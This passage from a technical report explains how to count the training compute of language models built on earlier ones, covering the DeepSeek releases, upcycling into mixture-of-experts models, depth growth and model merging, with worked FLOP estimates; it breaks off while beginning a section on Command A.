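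Some of that budget may not belong in the lineage. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used them to generate training data for V3.2. The specialists' weights did not pass into V3.2, so a lineage count leaves out their training and includes only the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of V3.2 itself. DeepSeek gives one figure for the whole budget, so the share that counts is unknown.

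### Where a new base begins

A new version inherits no training compute when its developer starts again from random weights. DeepSeek did this with V4, released in preview in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Flash, pretrained on 32 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro, pretrained on 33 trillion. V4-Pro has the same number of layers and the same width as V3, but it has more and larger experts and a different attention mechanism. DeepSeek also reused V3's tokenizer with small changes and built on V3's training data, but neither adds compute to V4's count.

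Context extension can also be part of pretraining rather than a separate stage. For the two V4 models, DeepSeek lengthened the sequences from 4K to 1 million tokens during pretraining, so the published token counts already include the extension. The formula still somewhat underestimates compute for the longest sequences, though V4's compressed attention reduces the error.

OpenRouter lists a V4-Flash release of 31 July 2026 as a "re-post-trained revision", and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it a fine-tune. The revised model keeps V4-Flash's pretraining compute and adds only the compute used for the new post-training. An experimental version that can process images builds on this revision.

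The next release, V4.1-Flash, is not a continuation of V4-Flash, even though V3.1 was a continuation of V3. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash in September as the smallest model in a new architecture family. According to a copy of DeepSeek's model card, the company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The newest version listed on OpenRouter is a snapshot of the same model from 17 October 2026.

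The training compute of V4.1-Flash is also harder to count, because the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Putting these figures into the formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In pretraining, a language model normally has to predict every token, so the higher result is probably closer to the true value.

| Base model | Tokens in the new training | Added compute (FLOP) | Lineage compute (FLOP) |
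|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V3.1 | 839 billion | 1.9 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V3.2 | 946 billion | 2.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 45 trillion | 2.2–4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.2–4.3 × 10²⁴ |

These figures use the 6ND formula and exclude post-training, V3's own context extension and the additional attention compute. V4-Flash has about twelve times V3.2's added compute but only about two-thirds of its lineage compute. In DeepSeek's tests, the V4-Flash base outperformed the V3.2 base on most benchmarks, which DeepSeek credits to better architecture, data and training methods. Lineage compute is therefore a poor guide to which model is stronger when one comes from an old base and the other from a more efficient new one.

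### Specialised models built in several steps

Different organisations may train successive models in the same line. Meta made Code Llama 7B by training Llama 2 7B further, mainly on program code, and academic researchers then trained Code Llama further on mathematical text to make Llemma 7B. Training Llama 2 7B took about 8 × 10²² FLOP. Zhu and colleagues counted 750 billion tokens of continued training between Llama 2 and Llemma, which adds about 3 × 10²² FLOP, most of it for Code Llama.

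Added compute shrank at each step, while lineage compute kept growing and passed 10²³ FLOP by the end of the chain. Llemma has the highest lineage compute of the three models, although its developers added the least.

Specialisation can also take far more training than the few hundred billion tokens used at each step of the Llama chain. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by training its general Qwen2.5 models on several trillion more tokens. A run of that size would count as a full pretraining effort if it had started from random weights, so readers can't tell from the label "continued pretraining" how much compute was added. A separate question is whether the earlier, more general training keeps its full value after such a long run, which researchers study by comparing continued models with models trained from scratch.

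### Grok 4 and reinforcement learning on an existing base

Closed developers rarely publish parameter or token counts, so an analyst may have only a rough statement of how one training stage compares with another. For example, when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had trained the model by applying reinforcement learning to the base model behind Grok 3, on a scale that rivalled pretraining.

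If Grok 3's pretraining took 10 units of compute and the reinforcement learning that produced Grok 4 took another 10, Grok 4's added compute is 10 units and its lineage compute is 20. Post-training traditionally adds only around 1%. An analyst who assumed that two models with the same base have nearly the same training compute would be wrong by a factor of two in this example.

However, a company can measure "scale" in chips, chip time or operations. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which usually uses processors less efficiently than pretraining does. If xAI meant equal chip time, and the chips ran at a third of their pretraining efficiency, the added compute would be only about 3 units and the lineage total about 13. A sensible entry for Grok 4 would give a range of 13 to 20 units and explain both readings. Even at the lower figure, Grok 4 added a larger share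 to its base's compute than V3.1 did to V3's.

### Which OpenAI releases share a base

OpenAI has published little about which of its products come from the same pretraining run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) provided the most useful evidence so far when it released the company's internal measurements of pretraining progress in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity, or loss. This is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better model would score lower.

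The measurements cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI measured base models rather than finished products, so the data can be used as a partial test of whether two releases came from the same base. Releases with exactly the same base must have the same loss, whatever post-training each received, so a difference in loss means that OpenAI changed the base between them.

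A difference in loss does not show how OpenAI changed the base model. Pretraining a new model from scratch and continuing to pretrain the old one could both lower the loss. They are harder to tell apart because the test text is OpenAI's code, and continued training on code would be especially likely to improve predictions of it. Equal losses are also weak evidence of a shared base if an analyst has to read them off a chart, where two unrelated models can look the same. The series is therefore better for ruling out an unchanged base than for establishing which model was built from which.

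Loss can't replace a compute figure either. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the data but wanted the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the recent fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better methods or data.

Some observers test models on events from each month of recent history to find out which ones share a base. If two releases' knowledge ends at the same date, they may have the same base. But continued pretraining can add recent knowledge to an old base, and a model may fail to use facts it has learned, so this evidence is only suggestive.

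A newer release can take less training compute than an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The estimate covers total training compute, so it applies whether OpenAI made the smaller model for GPT-5 or already had it. That distinction does affect GPT-5's added compute, which equals its lineage compute if the smaller model was new but includes only the later training if the model already existed.

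### How an unknown base affects the ranking

Suppose a closed developer trains a new base model with 10 units of compute, adds 1 unit of post-training, and releases the result. A year later it releases a second model, which outsiders estimate received 6 units of reinforcement learning. They don't know whether the second model reuses the first one's base or has a new, smaller base of 4 units.

| Release | Added compute | Lineage compute |
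|---|---|---|
| First release | 11 | 11 |
| Second release, if it reuses the base | 6 | 16 |
| Second release, if it has a new, smaller base | 10 | 10 |

Reusing the base makes the second release's added compute smaller and its lineage compute larger, so no single assumption about the base is conservative for both counts. In this example, the second release ranks below the first on added compute in both cases, but its rank on lineage compute depends on where the base came from.

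The table also assumes that the second release started from the first release's base model rather than the finished product. If it started from the finished product, it would also inherit the first release's post-training, and its lineage total would be 17. The difference would be far larger for a successor to a model like Grok 4.

A service can change the model behind a product name. OpenRouter's "DeepSeek Flash Latest" option, for example, always redirects to the newest model in the Flash family. It would have switched from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash, which has a different base and inherits none of V4-Flash's compute. A compute figure should therefore refer to a dated version rather than a product name, even where the law treats several versions as one model, as the European Union does with a developer's updates.

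## Counting larger models built from smaller ones

A developer can also make a new model larger than its parent by copying parts of the parent's network and training the enlarged model further. Lineage compute is still the sum of the compute used in each distinct stretch of training. But the number of parameters changes partway through, so a single 6ND calculation for the whole lineage gives the wrong answer. For one model from 2026, using the final parameter count with all the tokens in the lineage overstates the compute 27-fold.

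### How upcycling works

In each layer of a typical language model, a feed-forward block follows attention and processes each token separately. A dense model sends every token through the same feed-forward block. Upcycling, which Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues described in *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), turns a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model:

1. Copy a layer's feed-forward block several times, so that each copy becomes an expert. Copy the attention weights and everything else unchanged.
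2. Add a router, a small set of new weights that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the best few.
3. Make the experts differ from one another, for instance by adding random noise to their weights.
4. Continue training the whole model.

In their standard recipe, Komatsuzaki and colleagues replaced half of the feed-forward blocks with 32 experts each. They left out the third step and relied on training to make the experts diverge.

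Right after copying, all the experts in a layer are identical, so it doesn't matter which ones the router picks. If the router's weights on the chosen experts add up to one, the new model produces exactly the same output as its parent. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes upcycling as a built-in feature of training software, with an initialization that preserves the parent's output in this way.

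Identical experts are slow to specialise, and a model gains little from having 32 near-copies of one block, which is why developers take the third step. Besides adding noise, they can reset some of each expert's weights to random values. *SPRI* (2026) proposes deriving the differences between experts from the parent's own weight matrices.

This copying involves no training, so the parameter count can jump without any training compute. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built Marco-Mini, a model with 17.3 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 0.6 billion. They cut each feed-forward block into four slices and made 256 small experts from them. Each token uses eight of these experts, which together are twice as wide as the original block. The active parameter count therefore rose only to 0.86 billion, while the total grew almost 29-fold before any new training.

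### The two-stage formula

The parent's training and the training after upcycling each need their own term:

C = 6 × N_dense × D₁ + 6 × N_active × D₂

N_dense is the parent's parameter count, and D₁ is the number of tokens it was trained on. N_active is the number of active parameters in the upcycled model, and D₂ is the number of tokens in its further training. All the experts inherit the parent's training, so that training counts once, however many copies the developer made.

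Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on up to 36 trillion tokens, and Jiang and colleagues trained Marco-Mini on 5.1 trillion more. The compute for the original training is 6 × 0.6 billion × 36 trillion, or 1.30 × 10²³ FLOP, and the compute for the additional training is 6 × 0.86 billion × 5.1 trillion, or 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

| Way of counting Marco-Mini | Result (FLOP) | Compared with the two-stage formula |
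|---|---|---|
| Two-stage formula | 1.56 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Active parameters × all 41.1 trillion tokens | 2.12 × 10²³ | 1.4 |
| Total parameters × all 41.1 trillion tokens | 4.27 × 10²⁴ | 27 |
| Total parameters × new tokens only | 5.3 × 10²³ | 3.4 |
| Active parameters × new tokens only (added compute) | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.17 |

Using active parameters throughout is correct for a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch, but not here, because the parent processed its 36 trillion tokens with only 0.6 billion parameters.

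Jiang and colleagues list 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP as Marco-Mini's training compute, which matches the formula's result when the parent model's compute is included. For the smaller Marco-Nano, they list 1.40 × 10²³ FLOP, about 5% below the formula's result. Leaving out the parent would have reduced the Marco-Mini figure to about a sixth of the full total, so anyone comparing such figures across models should redo the arithmetic first. Some of Marco-Mini's training text was rewritten or translated by a larger Alibaba model. The count excludes that model's training compute because Marco-Mini inherited none of its weights.

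Added compute can also exceed inherited compute. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba trained Qwen2-7B on about 7 trillion tokens, upcycled it into Qwen2-57B-A14B, and trained the result on another 4.5 trillion. Going by their names, the parent has 7 billion parameters and the larger model has 57 billion, of which 14 billion are active. At these rounded sizes, the parent contributes 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the new training 3.8 × 10²³, for a total of 6.7 × 10²³. Using the larger model's active parameters for all 11.5 trillion tokens would give 9.7 × 10²³, which is 44% too high.

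Using the formula also requires knowing which checkpoint the developer started from. *Skywork-MoE* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 22 billion active parameters that the Chinese company Kunlun upcycled from its Skywork-13B. The public version of Skywork-13B was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens, but Kunlun started from an internal version trained on 2 trillion more. The inherited compute is therefore 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, not the 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP calculated from the public version's token count.

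For the second stage, Wei and colleagues report a training speed of 690 tokens per second on each of 1,536 processors, or about 92 billion tokens a day. Each day at that speed adds about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, so an analyst who knew how long the run lasted could estimate the added compute.

### How much training it takes to improve on the parent

Komatsuzaki and colleagues compared upcycling with training the dense parent for longer, using T5, a family of Google language models, and Vision Transformers, which classify images. The upcycled models clearly outperformed their dense counterparts after extra training that used about half as much compute as the parent's original training. Upcycling two sizes of T5 gave gains of 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, with 46% and 55% extra training. For one image model, a gain of one percentage point took 13% extra training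 with upcycling and 58% without.

The half is added to the parent's training compute, so these models had a lineage compute of about 1.5 times their parents'. The ratio in FLOP may differ somewhat because Komatsuzaki and colleagues measured compute mainly in processor time.

NVIDIA repeated the comparison on a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B, which had already been trained on 8 trillion tokens. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) trained each version on another trillion tokens of the same data and scored the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

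| Version | Loss on held-out text | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.623 | 59.3% |
| Dense model, trained further | 1.377 | 65.3% |
| Upcycled, same compute per token | 1.320 | 66.2% |
| Upcycled, more compute per token | 1.306 | 67.6% |

In their summary, He et al. compare a score of 67.6% for the upcycled model with 65.3% for the dense model, but the two did not use equal compute. At equal compute, upcycling improved the score by 0.9 points. Most of the improvement over the original model came from training on another trillion tokens, which raised the dense model's score by 6 points without upcycling. For the equal-compute upcycled model, the two-stage formula counts 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP from the original model and 9 × 10²² FLOP, an eighth as much, from the additional training.

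He et al. also measured how far the weights moved in a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. When they raised the learning rate back to its pretraining level, the average cosine similarity between the experts and the parent's feed-forward blocks fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. That is lower than for ordinary fine-tunes but far higher than for unrelated models, so the effect of the parent's training was still visible in the experts' weights.

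### When training from scratch is better

An upcycled model starts with a lower loss than a model with random weights, but its loss falls more slowly. With enough further training, a mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch catches up. In Komatsuzaki and colleagues' language experiments, this took new training equal to about 120% of the parent's training compute for each model. The two then performed equally well, even though the upcycled model's lineage compute was about 2.2 times the parent's and the other model's was only about 1.2 times.

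Other experiments found different crossing points. *OLMoE* (2024) upcycled a model with 1 billion parameters after 2 trillion tokens, trained it on 610 billion more and compared it with a model trained from scratch. The from-scratch model caught up using less than the parent's training budget, and the developers decided against upcycling for their main model. They also objected that an upcycled model has to keep some of its parent's design choices, such as how the initial weights were set.

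Wei and colleagues trained a dense model with 0.3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using an amount of compute they called C, and upcycled it into models with eight experts, two of them active for each token. When the new training used ⅔C, a model trained from scratch did about as well as one upcycled from an early checkpoint of the dense model. When the new training used 2C, the model trained from scratch beat every upcycled version. They concluded that developers should upcycle if the new training will use far less compute than the dense model's training did, and train from scratch if it will use at least twice as much.

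These experiments used very small models, and Wei and colleagues attributed the weakest upcycled results to too low a learning rate. Training was also measured in processor time, which includes the time processors spend exchanging data. In FLOP, the upper limit is about 1.7 times the parent's training compute, not 2. By the formula, Marco-Mini's new training used only a fifth of its parent's training compute, well within the range where upcycling should be worthwhile. For Qwen2-57B-A14B the ratio is about 1.3, where the rule is inconclusive.

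Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, looked for the relation behind such results. They trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for different lengths of time, upcycled them, and trained the results for different lengths of time again. For a given model size, the loss L followed

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

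where D₁ and D₂ are the token counts of the two stages, as before. A is a constant, E is the loss that no amount of data removes, and the three α values are positive. More tokens in either stage lower the loss. But α₃ log D₁ grows with the parent's training and partly cancels α₂, so the longer the parent trained, the more slowly the upcycled model improves. The term earned its place in the formula. For models with eight experts and two active, leaving it out tripled the prediction error, from 0.0031 to 0.0095.

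Liew and colleagues suggest that a long-trained dense model's weights are already close to the best values for a single block, so the copies tend to move apart and specialise little. This is the researchers' intuition, and they have no theory that predicts the term.

Training the parent for longer lowers the loss, but much less than the same proportional increase in second-stage training. In the version of their law that also covers model size, the published values are 0.043 for α₁, 0.085 for α₂ and about 0.0008 for α₃. With 100 billion tokens in the second stage, raising the parent's training from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the part of the loss that depends on data by about 5%. With a parent trained on 100 billion tokens, raising the second stage from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers it by about 14%.

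Liew and colleagues also calculated a break-even point D*. It is the number of tokens at which a model trained from scratch on D* tokens matches an upcycled model with D* tokens in each stage:

D* ≈ 4 × (N / 10⁹)^(−0.7 + 0.04 log(N / 10⁹)) billion tokens

N is the parent's parameter count. For a parent with 1 billion parameters, D* is 4 billion tokens, and it falls as the parent gets larger. Beyond D*, training from scratch is better.

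The exact threshold is not very reliable. With the published values, the two laws give losses within about 0.02 of each other from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens per stage, and the upcycling law's own error is about 0.015. The fit does support the conclusion that, over this range, a model whose training includes a full second set of tokens has nearly the same loss as one without it.

That result can be expressed as effective compute. With eight experts and two active, the upcycled model uses about 1.75 times as many parameters per token as its parent. If the parent's training took 1 unit of compute, training the upcycled model on the same number of tokens takes 1.75 units, so the lineage compute is 2.75 units. By then the parent's training no longer gives the model an advantage, and a model trained from scratch reaches the same loss with 1.75 units. The effective compute is therefore 1.75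 units, about 64% of the lineage compute.

Inherited compute can still be useful. The break-even calculation assumes that both stages use the same number of tokens, but Marco-Mini's parent was trained on seven times as many tokens as Marco-Mini's second stage. When Jiang and colleagues trained a similar model on only 100 billion tokens, upcycling reduced the loss much faster than training from scratch did. The parent's training helps most right after upcycling and helps less as the second stage continues.

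Counting inherited compute at full value therefore tends to overstate an upcycled model's strength, especially after a long second stage. Liew and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both found that a developer with no existing parent model should train one model directly instead of splitting the budget between a dense model and its upcycled successor. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) extends this work to two-stage pretraining in general and calls the diminishing benefit of a long-trained parent "saturation".

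### Experts that keep only part of the parent

If identical experts cause the slowdown, making them different at the start should reduce it. *Drop-Upcycling* (Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the weights of a random share of each expert's hidden units with random values that had the same average and spread as the originals. In the experiments, plain upcycling started well but improved slowly. The modified version improved about as fast as a model trained from scratch and stayed ahead of it throughout.

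The second stage in these runs usually used 500 billion tokens, after 1 trillion for the parent. By the formula, that takes somewhat less new compute than the parent used, so the experiments don't show whether the lead would last through a much longer second stage. Earlier experiments by He and colleagues showed no benefit from resetting half of each expert's weights, but they trained on only about 100 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues claim an advantage mainly for runs of hundreds of billions of tokens or more, so the two findings are compatible.

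In its headline comparison, the upcycling study reports that a model with 5.9 billion active parameters matched a dense model with 13 billion parameters using about a quarter of the training FLOP. If the dense model was trained on the study's usual 1 trillion tokens, its training took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training the upcycled model on 500 billion tokens took 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 23% as much, so the reported quarter appears to leave out the parent's training. With eight experts and two active, the parent would have had about 3.4 billion parameters, and training it on 1 trillion tokens would add another 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. If the count includes the parent, as lineage compute does, the reduction would be about half instead of three-quarters.

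All of the parent's training still belongs in the lineage when weights are erased, because each expert loses a different random selection. If each of eight experts loses half of its hidden units, the chance that a particular unit disappears from all of them is (½)⁸, or 0.4%. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a multimodal model with 128 experts per layer, each built from a random 1,024 of the parent's 14,336 hidden units. Each expert holds only a fourteenth of the original block, but nearly every unit survives in at least one of them.

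At the other extreme, *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) freezes the parent's feed-forward block instead of copying it, and trains masks that switch off different parts of the block. Each mask defines an expert. In the main design, each token uses two experts, each half as dense as the original block, which takes about the same arithmetic as the parent. The parameter count in the second term is therefore close to the parent's.

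Developers can also make the experts differ by training several copies of the parent on different data before combining them, a method called Branch-Train-MiX. In their comparison, Nakamura and colleagues took a dense model trained on 1 trillion tokens, trained three copies of it on a further 100 billion tokens each (one on Japanese, one on English and one on program code), and built the experts from all four models. Before the combined model's own training, the lineage totals 1.3 trillion tokens at the dense model's size, because the shared trillion counts once. Adding up the four models' separate totals would count it four times and give 4.3 trillion. The resulting model improved as slowly as one made by plain upcycling, so the extra 300 billion tokens helped little.

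### Depth growth

A developer can also enlarge a model by adding layers, which is called depth growth. Each layer of the larger model starts as a copy of a layer in the smaller one, and further training changes the copies independently. In stacking, a common version, the developer copies a model with n layers, removes the last m layers from the original and the first m from the copy, and puts the copy on top. The result has 2(n − m) layers, so a 32-layer model with m = 8 grows to 48 layers.

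The best-known early example is SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers grew from Mistral 7B in 2023. The count has the same two terms as for upcycling, except that both models are dense:

C = 6 × 7 billion × D₁ + 6 × 10.7 billion × D₂

Each trillion training tokens adds 4.2 × 10²² FLOP before the model is enlarged and 6.4 × 10²² FLOP afterwards. Using 10.7 billion parameters for all of the training would overstate the inherited compute by 53%. Duplicated layers count only once towards the inherited compute, since Mistral trained them only once.

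Developers still use the method. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes extending a model of about 8 billion parameters to 48 layers. The developers measured how much each layer changed the data passing through it, and chose the layers to duplicate from the 7th through the 29th, the stretch that changed the data least.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a T5 model enlarged by duplicating its layers soon improved on its parent, but did worse than an upcycled model given the same extra training. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a mixture-of-experts model enlarged in two ways from the same checkpoint. At equal compute, adding layers raised the average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while adding experts and using more of them per token raised it by 0.7. But that model already had 64 experts per layer and gained only eight, whereas Komatsuzaki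 and colleagues went from a single block to 32 experts.

The InfiX-V1 team also compared depth growth with training at full size from the start, counting the compute spent before the growth. In both cases, loss L and compute C followed L = a × C^(−0.0597), with a = 2.426 for full-size training and 2.394 with growth. Setting the two losses equal gives a ratio of growth compute to full-size compute of (2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597), or about 0.80. The grown model's effective compute is therefore about 1.25 times its lineage compute.

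That is the reverse of what Liew and colleagues found for upcycling, and timing may explain much of the difference. *UpLoop* (2026) notes that copying layers early in training saves compute because the first tokens pass through a shallower model. The InfiX-V1 team planned the growth in advance and enlarged the model when its progress began to slow. A developer who upcycles a finished model usually starts from a parent trained for its own sake, often far past the point where its progress began to slow. Full value can therefore be too low for a model whose growth was planned within one project, but is often too high for one built from a long-trained parent.

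When a model grows several times, the formula needs one term for each size:

C = 6 × (N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + N₃D₃ + …)

Each N is the number of active parameters during that stage. Duplicating experts without using more of them per token leaves N the same, even if the total parameter count doubles. InfiX-V1's developers enlarged it four times during pretraining. They first raised the number of active experts, then stacked layers, then duplicated the most-used experts, and finally raised the number of active experts again. The model ended with 14.4 billion active parameters after 13.36 trillion tokens. Using the final size for the whole run gives 6 × 14.4 billion × 13.36 trillion ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is an upper bound because the model was smaller for part of the run. An exact count would require the number of tokens used in each stage.

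## Counting merged models and models cut down from larger ones

A merged model is made by combining several earlier models, and a pruned model by cutting parts out of a larger one. Neither process involves training. Averaging four models of 13 billion parameters, for example, takes about as much arithmetic as training one of them on a single token. The difficulty is deciding which earlier training to count toward the new model.

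### Three kinds of merging

Some developers merge several checkpoints from one training run by averaging their weights. This smooths out fluctuations that arise because each training step uses only a small sample of text. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis on the subject, points out that the long-established practice of keeping a running average of the weights during training is the same operation.

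Others start several runs from one checkpoint, give each run the same kind of data in a different random order, and average the final weights. This reduces the effect of chance on the result.

Developers also combine specialists trained on different data into a single model, to give it the skills of all of them. *Command A* (Cohere, 2025) describes all three practices and a fourth, averaging a specialist with the model it came from to recover skills it lost while specialising. This averaging doesn't change the specialist's lineage compute, because that total already includes the earlier model's training.

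### Why averaging works

Averaging two models position by position makes sense only if the units in each position do similar jobs. Independently trained models don't meet this condition, but models that share a base usually do. *ACLArena* (2026) describes models that share a base as linearly connected, meaning that the weights on a straight line between two of them also work well.

An average can even be better than the models that went into it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, a study from ByteDance, explain this by treating the loss near its lowest point as a bowl:

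L(θ) ≈ L* + ½ δᵀHδ

Here θ is a model's weights, L* is the loss at the bottom of the bowl, δ is the model's displacement from the bottom, and H describes the bowl's curvature. A merged model's displacement is the average of its parents' displacements. If k models lie equally high in the bowl and their displacements are unrelated, most of the displacement cancels, and the merged model's excess loss is about 1/k of theirs. If they lie in the same spot, averaging them doesn't reduce the loss. This is why Li and colleagues saw smaller gains from merging once the learning rate was very low and the checkpoints were close together.

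The gains can be large earlier in training. For a ByteDance model with 10 billion active parameters, merging raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.3 to 61.6 without further training. Li and colleagues also trained a model with 1.3 billion active parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, then continued training it in two separate runs of 250 billion tokens each. One run kept the learning rate constant and the other lowered it in the usual way. Averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate run outperformed checkpoints from the other run at first and roughly matched them later.

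The averaged model comes from the constant-rate run up to the last checkpoint in the average, so its training compute covers at most 1.65 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND formula. The other run does not count, because none of its weights went into the average. For a model of this size, Li and colleagues recommend merging about ten checkpoints spaced 8 billion tokens apart. Adding up the token totals of ten such checkpoints would give about 16 trillion tokens, nearly ten times too many.

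The weighting used to average models does not change the compute count. Li and colleagues found that simple and weighted averages performed about equally well late in training, and *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports that a simple average gave the lowest and steadiest loss on a small model.

Averaging can also rescue a failed run. When the loss of one small model jumped and did not recover, Li and colleagues averaged three checkpoints from before the jump and resumed training from there. The training between the last of those checkpoints and the failure used compute, but it did not contribute to the new weights, so it is not part of the lineage.

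### The Joint Research Centre study's rule

In their study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues count compute that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights. Merging creates new weights from old ones, so Erben and colleagues include the training compute of every model in the merge. They do not add up compute for an ensemble, which keeps its models separate and selects among their answers.

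For specialists with a common base, the count-once rule gives:

C = C_base + C₁ + C₂ + … + C_k

C_base is the compute of the shared base, and each other term is the compute one specialist received after leaving it.

Erben and colleagues warn that counting the full compute of every model in a merge overstates the gain in capability, because merging brings diminishing returns on training compute. A merge of specialists often combines existing skills. Li and colleagues cite an earlier merge of WizardLM, a general model, with WizardMath, which scored 66.3 on school mathematics problems, up from 2.2 for WizardLM alone. The skill came from WizardMath, so the increase doesn't show that the merged model was better at mathematics than WizardMath.

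The overstatement matters most when the separate runs are long. If eight specialists each receive a tenth of the base model's compute, the merged model's lineage totals 1.8 times the base's compute. If each receives as much as the base did, the lineage totals nine times the base's compute, although each specialist's own total is only twice the base's.

### OLMo 2

The OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are a good test of the rule because Ai2 published its token counts. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a long pretraining stage followed by a short stage on better data, called mid-training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Ai2 ran mid-training three times from the same checkpoint, each time on 50 billion tokens in a different order, and averaged the resulting models. For the 13B and 32B models, it averaged the models from three runs of 100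 billion tokens and one of 300 billion.

| Model | Shared pretraining | Mid-training runs | Lineage tokens | Runs' totals added together | Reported compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90 trillion | 3 × 50 billion | 4.05 trillion | 11.85 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5 trillion | 3 × 100 billion + 300 billion | 5.6 trillion | 20.6 trillion | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06 trillion | 3 × 100 billion + 300 billion | 6.66 trillion | 24.8 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

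Ai2's token totals follow the same rule as the lineage column. The paper is less consistent about pretraining. It gives 7 trillion tokens for the 32B model in one place, but the learning-rate schedule ended after about 6 trillion, which supports the lower figure.

Walsh and colleagues trained three copies of the 7B model on each of six data mixes, then compared the model made by averaging the three with the best single copy. On a set of multiple-choice tests, the model had scored 69.6 before mid-training. The best single copies scored between 73.4 and 77.5, and averaging added another 0.3 to 2.0 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training a single copy, though training the other two took twice as much compute. Averaging did not always help. For one mix, the averaged model scored 43.0 on 200 school mathematics problems, compared with 60.5 for the best single copy.

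Each averaged model also used three times the mid-training compute of a single copy, so the comparison can't show whether one run on 150 billion tokens would have done better.

For OLMo 2, counting all the copies instead of one makes little difference. The two extra copies account for 2.5% of the training compute in the 7B model's lineage. Even for the 13B model, all four mid-training runs together account for 11%, below the 20% threshold under which Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from detailed tracking. Counting the shared pretraining three or four times would be a much larger error.

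### Candidates left out of the merge

Lineage compute leaves out discarded branches, including runs that a developer trained as candidates for a merge. For example, according to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Ai2 also trained several candidates for the 1B model, the smallest OLMo 2 model, but released the third one instead of an average. Its lineage includes 50 billion tokens of mid-training, compared with 150 billion for the 7B model.

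The runs left out of a merged model can together use far more compute than the runs averaged into it. The six comparisons on the 7B model used 18 runs of 50 billion tokens each. The released model is an average of three runs, so at least 15 of the 18, or 750 billion tokens, are not in its lineage. Walsh and colleagues also used 130 billion tokens in 19 small trials of mathematics data.

Erben and colleagues justify leaving out such branches by comparing them to general research, which improves later models without being part of any one of them. The comparison is less convincing for candidates than for early experiments, because picking the best of several runs improves the released model, and the developer could not have picked it without training the others. But counting the rejected candidates would turn lineage compute into a measure of the whole project's compute, and outsiders rarely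 know how many candidates a developer tried. It is better to record them separately where the developer reports them.

The rule also creates an abrupt boundary. A common way to merge specialists, set out in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), is

θ_merged = θ₀ + c₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + c_k(θ_k − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the base model's weights, θ₁ to θ_k are the specialists' weights, and each c sets how much of a specialist's change to include. A specialist with c = 0.01 counts in full, and one with c = 0 does not count at all, although the two merged models would be nearly identical. A negative c also counts, because the specialist's training still shaped the result. Any rule based on whose weights passed into a model will have this boundary somewhere, so an analyst should check the merging recipe for specialists with very small coefficients.

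### Two rounds of merging in Command A

Command A, a model with 111 billion parameters that Cohere released in 2025, went through two rounds of merging:

1. Cohere fine-tuned the base model to follow instructions.
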